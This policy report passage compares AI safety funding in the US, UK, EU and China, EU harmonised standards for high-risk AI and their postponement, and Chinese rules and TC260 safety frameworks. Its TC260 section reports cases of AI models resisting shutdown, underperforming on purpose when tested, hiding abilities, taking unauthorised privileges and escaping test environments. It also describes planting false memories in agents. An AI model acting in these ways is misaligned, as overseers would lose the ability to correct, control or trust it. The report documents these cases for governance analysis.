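NSF has since archived the call for safe learning systems, and Granted AI lists no open round. The closest thing to a successor is the program on interpretability, control and robustness promised in the AI Action Plan. The promised program is more ambitious than the archived call and closer to the main concerns of AI safety researchers. There is little public sign of it so far, so the promise counts as unverifiable for now. If agencies launch the program, a call with a budget would be easy to find.

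### British grants for alignment

The UK has the largest dedicated fund among the examples here. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute awarded £27 million to 60 projects in March 2026. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The program, the Alignment Project, covers subjects from mathematics to economics, and a second round was due to open in the summer. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026). About one in thirteen succeeded, so a shortage of interested researchers does not seem to limit spending.

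The £27 million combines British public money with about £5.6 million committed by OpenAI and contributions from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Some of it goes abroad, as the winners work in eight countries. It's good for the field that companies help pay for research on their own products' risks, but a comparison of national budgets should leave out their share.

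UK Research and Innovation has put more emphasis on social ethics. In 2023 it gave £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton that studies how AI can benefit society and whom it might harm. It has also worked with the institute on an £8.5 million program, announced in 2024, on protecting society from problems such as deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Adding the Responsible AI UK grant to the Alignment Project's funding would more than double the total. The combined figure would be reasonable for assessing the 2021 strategy's broader promise to protect the public, but it would overstate what Britain spends on controlling advanced models.

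*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a yes-or-no indicator for whether a government has "dedicated funding or a funding program for AI safety research", based on evidence from funders' and institutes' websites, among other sources. An indicator of this kind could easily miss the difference in scale between Britain and China, because it cannot distinguish £27 million from a single grant of RMB 500,000.

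### Horizon Europe and the problem of the total

Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021–2027, and its last work programme covers 2026–2027. There seems to be no published figure for safety's share of its calls, and the Commission and the European Court of Auditors give different totals for AI. For 2021–2022, the auditors' total is €1.4 billion and the Commission's is €3 billion or more, so a hypothetical €100 million for safety would be 7% of the first total but about 3% of the second.

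The calls also mix subjects. A 2021 call, "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI", has a single budget covering two safety subjects, robustness and transparency, and one that is not, energy efficiency. To separate the safety funding from the rest, a researcher would have to read the winning proposals or, if those were unavailable, their public summaries. The 2026–27 calls would require the same work, and many of their projects have barely begun.

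The EU relies more on scoring than the other funders here. Experts grade Horizon Europe proposals on excellence, impact and the quality of the work plan. Under the standard forms, they also consider whether the system is technically robust if a project develops or uses AI. This could improve hundreds of projects that don't study AI safety, such as medical tools or farm robots. Applicants could equally write a confident paragraph about robustness without changing their projects. Because robustness has no separate score, the results don't show whether a weak answer ever led to a rejection.

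### Ethics as a form

Most funders screen applications for research ethics. Horizon Europe applicants complete an ethics self-assessment, and UK Research and Innovation asks applicants about ethics and responsible research. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's 2026 application rules cover research integrity and science ethics, and Chinese institutions must also follow national measures for ethics review.

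Such screening usually covers how scientists do the research, such as whether participants consent, whether personal data are protected and whether an experiment could hurt someone. A project to build a deceptive chatbot could pass if it didn't misuse anyone's data, while a harmless survey about chatbots might need months of paperwork. The screening forms reach nearly every project, which a small safety program can't, so they would be a good place to ask how people might misuse a new model.

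The timing of ethics reviews can limit their influence. HKBU (2024) told staff applying to NSFC's explainable AI program to file an ethics or safety application with the university by April 3 if their project raised such issues. The grant application was due on April 12. Ethics approval usually took 25 working days, so the committee would normally still be reviewing the project when the proposal went to NSFC. The committee could stop or change the project later, but it had little chance to shape the design that NSFC's reviewers scored.

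### Work that funding records miss

A lot of safety research is funded by grants that aren't labelled as safety research. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of whether AI models handle dangerous scientific questions safely, acknowledges support from the US Navy's and Air Force's research offices, DARPA, NASA and several NSF grants, one of them for an institute on cyber threats. A search for grants with "AI safety" in the title could easily have missed all of these. The military offices allowed the researchers to publish, but classified work on testing or controlling AI leaves no public record of an award, and there may be a substantial amount of it in both the United States and China.

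Company spending is the other large gap. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Such a pledge could be worth far more than NSF's whole program, but outsiders could not check from public records whether OpenAI kept it. Chinese companies also do safety research. In 2024 Concordia AI identified ByteDance's Responsible AI team as one of 11 key groups, and no NSFC budget would include the team's salaries.

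Award records also do not show whether anyone used the results. One of NSF's 11 teams might prove that a robot's controller always stays within safe limits, but every manufacturer might ignore the proof because the method is too slow. To find out, someone would have to follow each project for years after the grant ended and ask developers which tests they run before a release and where those tests came from.

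## European standards and the postponed rules for high-risk AI

In the EU, many of the tests that developers run before releasing high-risk AI are supposed to come from technical standards. The AI Act's requirements for these systems are short and rely heavily on words such as "appropriate". Lawmakers left the detail to two private organizations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their standards were late, and in July 2026 lawmakers cited the delay as a main reason for postponing the requirements.

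### How harmonised standards work

The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which they can turn down. If they accept, a committee of experts writes a draft, and the national standards bodies put it out for public comment, a stage called the Enquiry. The national bodies normally hold a Formal Vote on the final text. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

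Citation gives the standard its legal effect. If a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that the burden of proof then falls on the authorities. A provider can demonstrate compliance another way, but that usually takes more work and carries more legal risk. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organizations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

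The EU has written product law this way since 1985. The method works well for questions such as how much force a toy must withstand without breaking. The AI Act applies it to discrimination and privacy as well as physical safety.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission's current request for standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules). Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each standard must also have an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the act, so that providers can see which requirements the standard leaves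 out.

The Commission ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, to meet the act's quality management requirement because the two texts define "risk" differently. In the Commission's request, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a company cannot treat it as a danger to its own business goals. The decision gave the JTC 21 committee more work when it was already behind schedule, but it also kept the original commitment from being redefined.

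### Human oversight, from the guidelines to the draft standard

Human oversight is a good commitment to trace because it appears at every stage. The 2019 ethics guidelines, which the 2018 Coordinated Plan had promised, listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. They described three arrangements, in which a person could intervene in every decision, monitor the system and step in when needed, or control the whole activity, including whether to use AI at all. Systems with less oversight would need more testing and stricter governance. The guidelines were written by experts and covered all AI, but they were voluntary.

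Article 14 of the AI Act made human oversight a legal duty. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes it as a mandatory control for every high-risk system. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Providers either build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organization that uses it.

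The act is especially strict about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. But Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so most AI that the guidelines covered has no such duty. The act also narrowed the experts' broadest idea, control over whether to use AI at all, to a power to disregard a system or not use it in a particular situation.

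The Commission's request added almost nothing to Article 14's requirements on human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already listed human oversight. The 2025 version gives it two sentences, which tell CEN and CENELEC to write specifications covering everything in Article 14. Accuracy, by comparison, gets four paragraphs, including a definition. Elsewhere, the 2025 version refers to specific oversight requirements for particular sectors or uses and points to the section with those two sentences, but that section contains no such requirements, probably because of a drafting mistake. The Commission therefore left JTC 21 to decide whether overseeing a recruitment tool should differ from overseeing a medical scanner.

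The draft standard is much more detailed. In March 2026 the Serbian standards body's register, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still listed a single document on transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 later split them, and the German standards body published the draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, in August. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes several practical problems that Article 14 leaves open:

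- how quickly a person has to react
- what to do when nobody could intervene in real time
- what happens when the overseer has too much to watch
- how to test for automation bias
- how to keep the people who review biometric matches independent of each other

The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. How well these measures protect people depends largely on when a provider may rely on review after the event. Reviewing a sample of rejected job applications every month could reveal a pattern of discrimination, but a review would come too late to stop a machine that can injure someone in half a second.

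| Step | What became more precise | What was lost or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Plan, 2018 | Ethics to be part of design | No mention of what an overseer does |
| Ethics guidelines, 2019 | Three kinds of oversight | No legal force |
| AI Act, Article 14, 2024 | A binding duty and a list of what overseers must be able to do | Most AI systems; the broadest form of control |
| Commission's request, 2025 | All of Article 14 to be covered, with verifiable criteria where applicable | Requirements for particular uses |
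| Draft standard, 2026 | Reaction times, bias tests, ways to override or stop a system | Voluntary and unfinished |
| Amended AI Act, 2026 | Fixed new dates | 12 to 16 months, and many systems already on sale |

The EU's commitment became more precise at almost every step, but it covered fewer systems and took effect later. It counts as diluted because the rules were postponed, though it is still far stronger than the 2019 guidelines.

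A product standard also has limited influence over the person overseeing the system. A hospital could buy a scanner with an excellent override button and still give the doctor only ten seconds per image. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. One of the criteria the Commission uses to check draft standards is that requirements should concern the product and its design, not an organization's competence or resources. That criterion suits a simple appliance but is awkward for oversight, which depends heavily on staff and time. The draft does include a clause on the competence of people who review biometric matches.

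### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the final act. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

The Commission issued the revised request on June 23, 2025, and set a deadline of August 31 for the standards. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work plan, which made the plan due only about a week before the standards, so probably nobody expected them to meet the August deadline.

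CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and the public Enquiry would go ahead. If the Enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the Formal Vote and leave the comments for the next version of the standard. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

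The law firm CMS reports that supporters thought these measures balanced speed with openness. Critics objected that a smaller group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, and some drafters expected serious harm to the process. The fast-tracked drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where ordinary people have the most at stake, so it is a pity that useful public comments on them might have to wait for a second edition.

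| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 14, 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Submitted for Enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted for Enquiry, May 28, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended October 7, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2, 18282, 18283, 18284, 18285 | Transparency, cybersecurity, bias, datasets, conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

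The prefix "pr" marks a draft. The quality management standard was published without it in the summer of 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard supporting the act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the standard's citation in October. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists the other drafts.

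EN 18286 mostly concerns how a provider organizes its work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify, including processes for risk management and human oversight. The standards on those two subjects are still unfinished. A provider can therefore follow an approved standard for managing compliance before there are approved specifications for much of what the law requires.

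EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its Enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027 and the human oversight standard around August 2027. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* lists May 30, 2027, as the publication date for logging, which fits this estimate. These drafts look unlikely to meet the late 2026 target. The Commission may also have to extend its request again, because it expires on February 28, 2027.

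### Whether a technical committee can settle questions of rights

Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. Engineers can specify how to measure that gap and how large a sample to use, but whether three percentage points is acceptable is a legal and political question. A standard on bias could settle it for the whole EU by setting a limit. Without one, each company has to decide for itself.

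The Commission's own criteria push the committee towards answering such questions, because a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests must be reproducible. These are good rules for a standard, but JTC 21 makes more decisions about rights as it writes more precise requirements.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, citing a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, and that the people who write them should therefore work in the open. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

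The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and put 13 questions to the European Commission in September 2025. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the results. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They advise on the law and review drafts but do not write them. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

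The Commission refused the main request, which was to apply the rules for its own expert groups. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies from JTC 21 and deprive it of their technical knowledge. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it is a weak argument against naming them, because their engineers can still contribute expertise when the public knows who employs them.

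CEN and CENELEC's online platform currently shows even the Commission only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not yet law, so the court rulings on public access to standards do not apply to them. The Commission may well be right about the law, but this means people have a right to read a standard only once it has legal effect, when most of the choices in it are already settled.

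In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC confirmed that working documents should stay within the organizations involved. They pointed to the public Enquiry, a website for JTC 21 and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. They said they had gone further than usual to keep people informed, and these channels support that claim.

Evidence on who takes part in JTC 21 is limited. According to the Commission, a 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of its members. This is only weak evidence against the claim that industry dominates the committee, because the results are on the closed platform, the "independent" group could include consultants with corporate clients, and a count of members does not show who has time to attend every meeting and write the text.

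Four organizations with EU funding represent wider interests:

| Organization | Represents | Average EU funding a year, for all its standards work | Role in AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
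| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Equinet, an equality group, and 5Rights, a children's rights group, also take part. These organizations have influence, particularly ANEC, which worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. But none of the four in the table exists mainly to defend fundamental rights, and the one with the most important position represents businesses.

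The Commission told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months, but its own 2025 request requires a report every three months.

JTC 21 is a reasonable place to decide how to measure bias or test an override, but a poor place to decide how much discrimination or risk people should accept, especially while the public cannot tell who is deciding. The Commission could instead write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. These would carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards, and the Commission would be openly responsible for the choices in them. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate.

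### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. These led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
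| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| National sandboxes for supervised testing | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
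| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | Equivalent rules to follow under machinery law by August 2, 2028 |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from December 2, 2026 |

The delay also has a permanent effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Lawmakers clarified that this exemption covers a type and model rather than each copy. A company that sells one unit of a recruitment system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements. The 16-month delay exempts another 16 months' worth of new systems.

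Many AI products change so often that they will probably lose the exemption soon, but companies now have a reason to argue that each change is minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. That date was already in the 2024 act, although the law firm Cooley lists it as an extension.

Other amendments narrow the rules. AI that only assists a user or makes a product more efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where product law already gives equal protection. It can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring systems after sale and will publish a voluntary one instead. None of these seems disastrous. The machinery change carries the most risk, because the Commission still has to write the replacement rules.

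Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's more permissive proposals. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council kept this requirement but shortened the registration form. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, although more companies can now use such data this way.

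The most important addition is the ban on "nudifier" apps and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the European Parliament added it to the Commission's proposal. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system made for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A user breaks it only by trying to make the material. Some providers of general image generators will therefore have to build in safeguards, a new binding safety duty in a law mostly about reducing burdens.

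Parliament and the Council also gave the Commission's AI Office more power. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies and impose daily penalties until they cooperate.

### The arguments for and against delay

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the standards were late and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late being set up. Without standards, thousands of companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or "effective" oversight meant. Large companies could have hired lawyers and consultants, but small ones would have struggled. Authorities in different countries might also have reached different conclusions about the same product.

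The argument against delay is that the duties are in the act itself and do not depend on any standard. A bank can already test its credit system for bias and give staff the power to overrule it. The people whose applications that system rejects are harmed by the delay, and the Commission has withdrawn the proposed law that would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm from AI. Delay also creates a bad incentive, because some of the companies helping to write the standards benefit when the standards are late. The record suggests more ordinary causes, though. The subject is new and difficult, and the Commission had to rewrite its request for standards once the act was final.

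The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the dates now in law as the deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start that would have protected people sooner.

Some delay was justified because the rules would have been hard to enforce fairly in August 2026, but the way lawmakers delayed them is harder to justify. They could have required systems already on sale to comply eventually, as they do for systems used by public authorities. They could also have postponed only the duties that still lacked a standard. The Commission cited the quality management standard in October 2026, but providers do not need a quality management system under the act until December 2027 at the earliest.

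### General-purpose models kept their dates

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, started on time. Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. For models that were already on the market, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, a date that the Digital Omnibus did not change.

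These developers had a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote it in less than a year, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups. They published it in July 2025, about two months late but just before the duties began. Its safety and security chapter covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers that sign must write a safety framework, test for these risks and set out in advance which levels of risk they will not accept.

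The code took less time to write partly because its drafters did not need agreement among national standards bodies. Their job was also easier because only a small number of companies develop the most advanced models, whereas high-risk AI ranges from exam grading to medical devices. A single EU office enforces the general-purpose rules, so nobody had to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities. The comparison therefore does not prove that a code would have worked equally well for high-risk systems.

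The commitment on general-purpose models counts as operationalized because it has a responsible office, a date that was kept and binding duties. The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because a developer can use it to demonstrate compliance but following it creates no presumption of conformity. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both must still obey the act, but they can show compliance in other ways. Until July 2026 the Commission could have formally approved the code and given it general validity across the EU. Lawmakers removed that power in the Digital Omnibus because they did not consider it strictly necessary.

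## Chinese safety frameworks, standards and ethics reviews

China had binding rules for public chatbots a year before the EU's AI Act came into force, and it added detailed tests about six months after those rules. Most of the tests concern what a model writes. Chinese officials have also written in more detail each year about AI that escapes human control, but so far they have required companies to do very little about it.

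### From ethical principles to binding rules

In its 2017 plan the State Council promised ethical norms by 2020, a code of conduct for people who design AI, and supervision of algorithms from design to results. An expert committee under the science ministry published eight governance principles in June 2019, including fairness, privacy and controllability. In September 2021 the committee added a longer set of ethical norms for people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. These norms say that anyone may refuse an AI service, leave it or stop the system at any time, and that AI should always remain under human control. Neither document carries penalties, but the State Council had promised norms, so the commitment on ethics counts as operationalized, although the fuller code came a year late.

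The binding rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, usually together with other ministries.

| In force | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Let users switch off personalization; file algorithms that can sway public opinion |
| January 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Check users' identities; label content that could mislead |
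| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Use lawful training data; keep output in line with "core socialist values"; pass a security assessment and file services that can sway public opinion |
| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Add visible and hidden labels |
| July 2026 | AI companions | Intervene when a user is in danger; offer no virtual partners to minors |

The 2023 rules do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing it. The supervision that the State Council promised in 2017 had no such limit, so this commitment counts as diluted. The rules are strict within their narrower scope, however, and took effect early.

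Regulators changed the companion rules between the draft and the final text, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final text replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Regulators made the rules on children stricter by adding the ban on virtual partners and requiring parental consent for users under 14.

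Legislators have done less. When they revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, they added an article in which the state promises better AI ethics rules and risk monitoring. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article creates no new duties for developers. A general AI law is still only a proposal.

### The test before launch

The most detailed safety tests are in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which the market regulator (SAMR) and the national standards administration (SAC) issued in April 2025 and which took effect that November. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as voluntary, but to launch a chatbot in China, a company must file it with the CAC and, as China Media Project explains, meet the regulator's standards first. The standard is therefore compulsory in practice for anyone who needs the CAC's approval.

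Developers must revise their bank of 2,000 or more test questions at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values, such as undermining national unity | 8 |
| Discrimination | 9 |
| Commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets | 5 |
| Harm to individuals' rights, health or privacy | 7 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output in specialized services | 2 |

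An earlier version of the requirements, from February 2024, set numerical pass marks for these tests. Testers had to draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit stopped developers from passing by making a model refuse everything.

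The political group is listed first and appears broad, judging by sample questions. China Media Project found questions in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. The discrimination group has more entries than the political one, and several of the other entries would be familiar to a European regulator. None of the 31 entries concerns a model that resists human control or helps someone build a weapon.

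### Three versions of the safety framework

Those subjects appear in a separate series of documents from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance. TC260 has issued a new version of its framework every September since 2024.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future risk, listed under ethics | Could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; prevention becomes a governing principle | Linked to models that have already resisted shutdown or deceived testers |
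| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | More on terrorists' access to weapons knowledge and on malicious versions of open models | More on complex cyberattacks that anyone can order in plain language |
| Agents | No separate treatment | Part of the reason for the update | A risk category of their own and a nine-page appendix |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers loss of control in one sentence, about AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. A table at the end matches every risk with technical countermeasures, but the only countermeasure for loss of control is emergency management for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, which would do little about a system that copied itself elsewhere.

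TC260's measure against cyberattacks is a worse match for the risk. It protects a model from tampering but doesn't protect people from attacks carried out with the model. TC260's recommendations on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are better. They say developers should keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training and trace how customers use their systems.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the changes in version 2.0. The drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and wrote that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. They also acknowledged that a model can give extremists knowledge about weapons by retrieving documents that were left out of its training data. The countermeasure the paper quotes, excluding sensitive training data, does not stop retrieval and appeared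 in nearly the same words in version 1.0. For open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, the drafters asked only for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread.

The biggest change is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee says that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. TC260 also lists unexpected behavior among the defects of current models. A model might take system privileges without permission, hide its real abilities from testers or refuse a user's instructions. A text box describes reported cases in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they recognized a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

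TC260 names no models, but there were well-known cases that summer. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. In August a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Loss of control thus changed from a speculative risk to one with actual examples between the first and third versions.

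The document separates four sources of risk from agents: identity and permissions, planning, the tools an agent calls, and its memory. For instance, an attacker might plant a false entry in an agent's memory that causes it to leak data weeks later. The document also describes agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, which is neither ordinary misuse nor a technical fault.

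The 2026 text still puts development first in its principles, as the 2024 text did. Both also count foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk, which is hard to fit into any definition of safety other than China's *anquan*.

### What guidance without legal force can achieve

None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee products. Companies still have good reason to read the framework as a preview of future rules, because the CAC guided the drafting and also decides which chatbots may launch.

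Guidance can also prompt work on standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does with NIST's voluntary risk framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing to make new binding law.

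Labels on AI-generated content are the best example of guidance that became law. TC260 called for visible and hidden labels in its September 2024 framework, and they became compulsory a year later. But the CAC published draft labeling rules within a week of the framework, so it had evidently already decided to require labels.

TC260's proposal in version 1.0 to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a certain threshold had no regulation behind it and fared worse. More than two years later, no regulator seems to have adopted it. The requirement would have resembled the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order and covered powerful models regardless of their influence on public opinion.

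Policy on AI agents is moving faster. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a joint policy document on agents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) introduces. According to The Straits Times, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The document names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. "Opinions" of this kind direct officials and normally set no penalties for companies, so the document is still some way from being a binding rule for developers.

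### Which risks reached the standards

TC260's draft list of January 2025 covers 24 existing and future standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the list includes several severe risks, among them loss of control, alignment and the use of AI for cyberattacks. Progress has been very uneven.

| Risk in the frameworks | Standard or guideline | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
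| Illegal or harmful output | Basic requirements for generative AI services | In force since November 2025 |
| Poor or unlawful training data | Specifications for training and fine-tuning data | In force since November 2025 |
| Unlabeled AI content | Labeling standard | Mandatory since September 2025 |
| Unsafe use of agents | Guideline on deploying and using agents | Released July 2026 |
| Risks of different severity | Grading standard | A drafting priority for 2026 |
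| Loss of control | Guide to building safety guardrails | Planned in January 2025; guardrails a drafting priority for 2026 |

The finished standards cover content and data. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft of the training data standard, came out five months before version 1.0 of the framework, so these standards are ahead partly because they were started earlier. Content and data are also easier to test, because an examiner can read an answer or sample a dataset, while nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would resist shutdown.

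The industry ministry has a separate standards committee, which in March 2025 published plans to work on interpretability, risk grading and agents over two to three years. Industry associations can move faster, but companies don't have to follow their standards. The China Software Industry Association released *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* in October 2025, and it took effect the same day.

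TC260 set up a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, WG9, in March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, as chair, and officials from the national cyber emergency center and a police research institute among the vice-chairs. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were more immediate: risk grading, companies' security maturity, AI companions, agents, guardrails and personal data.

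Since then TC260 has published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Concordia AI judged that the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though it also covers limits on an agent's autonomy. The guideline on agents followed on July 1. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as guidance for people and organizations that assess, deploy, run and retire agents, so it mainly concerns users' security rather than how developers train models. TC260 had not updated its 2025 list of planned standards by April 2026, and there is no sign of a finished standard on loss of control.

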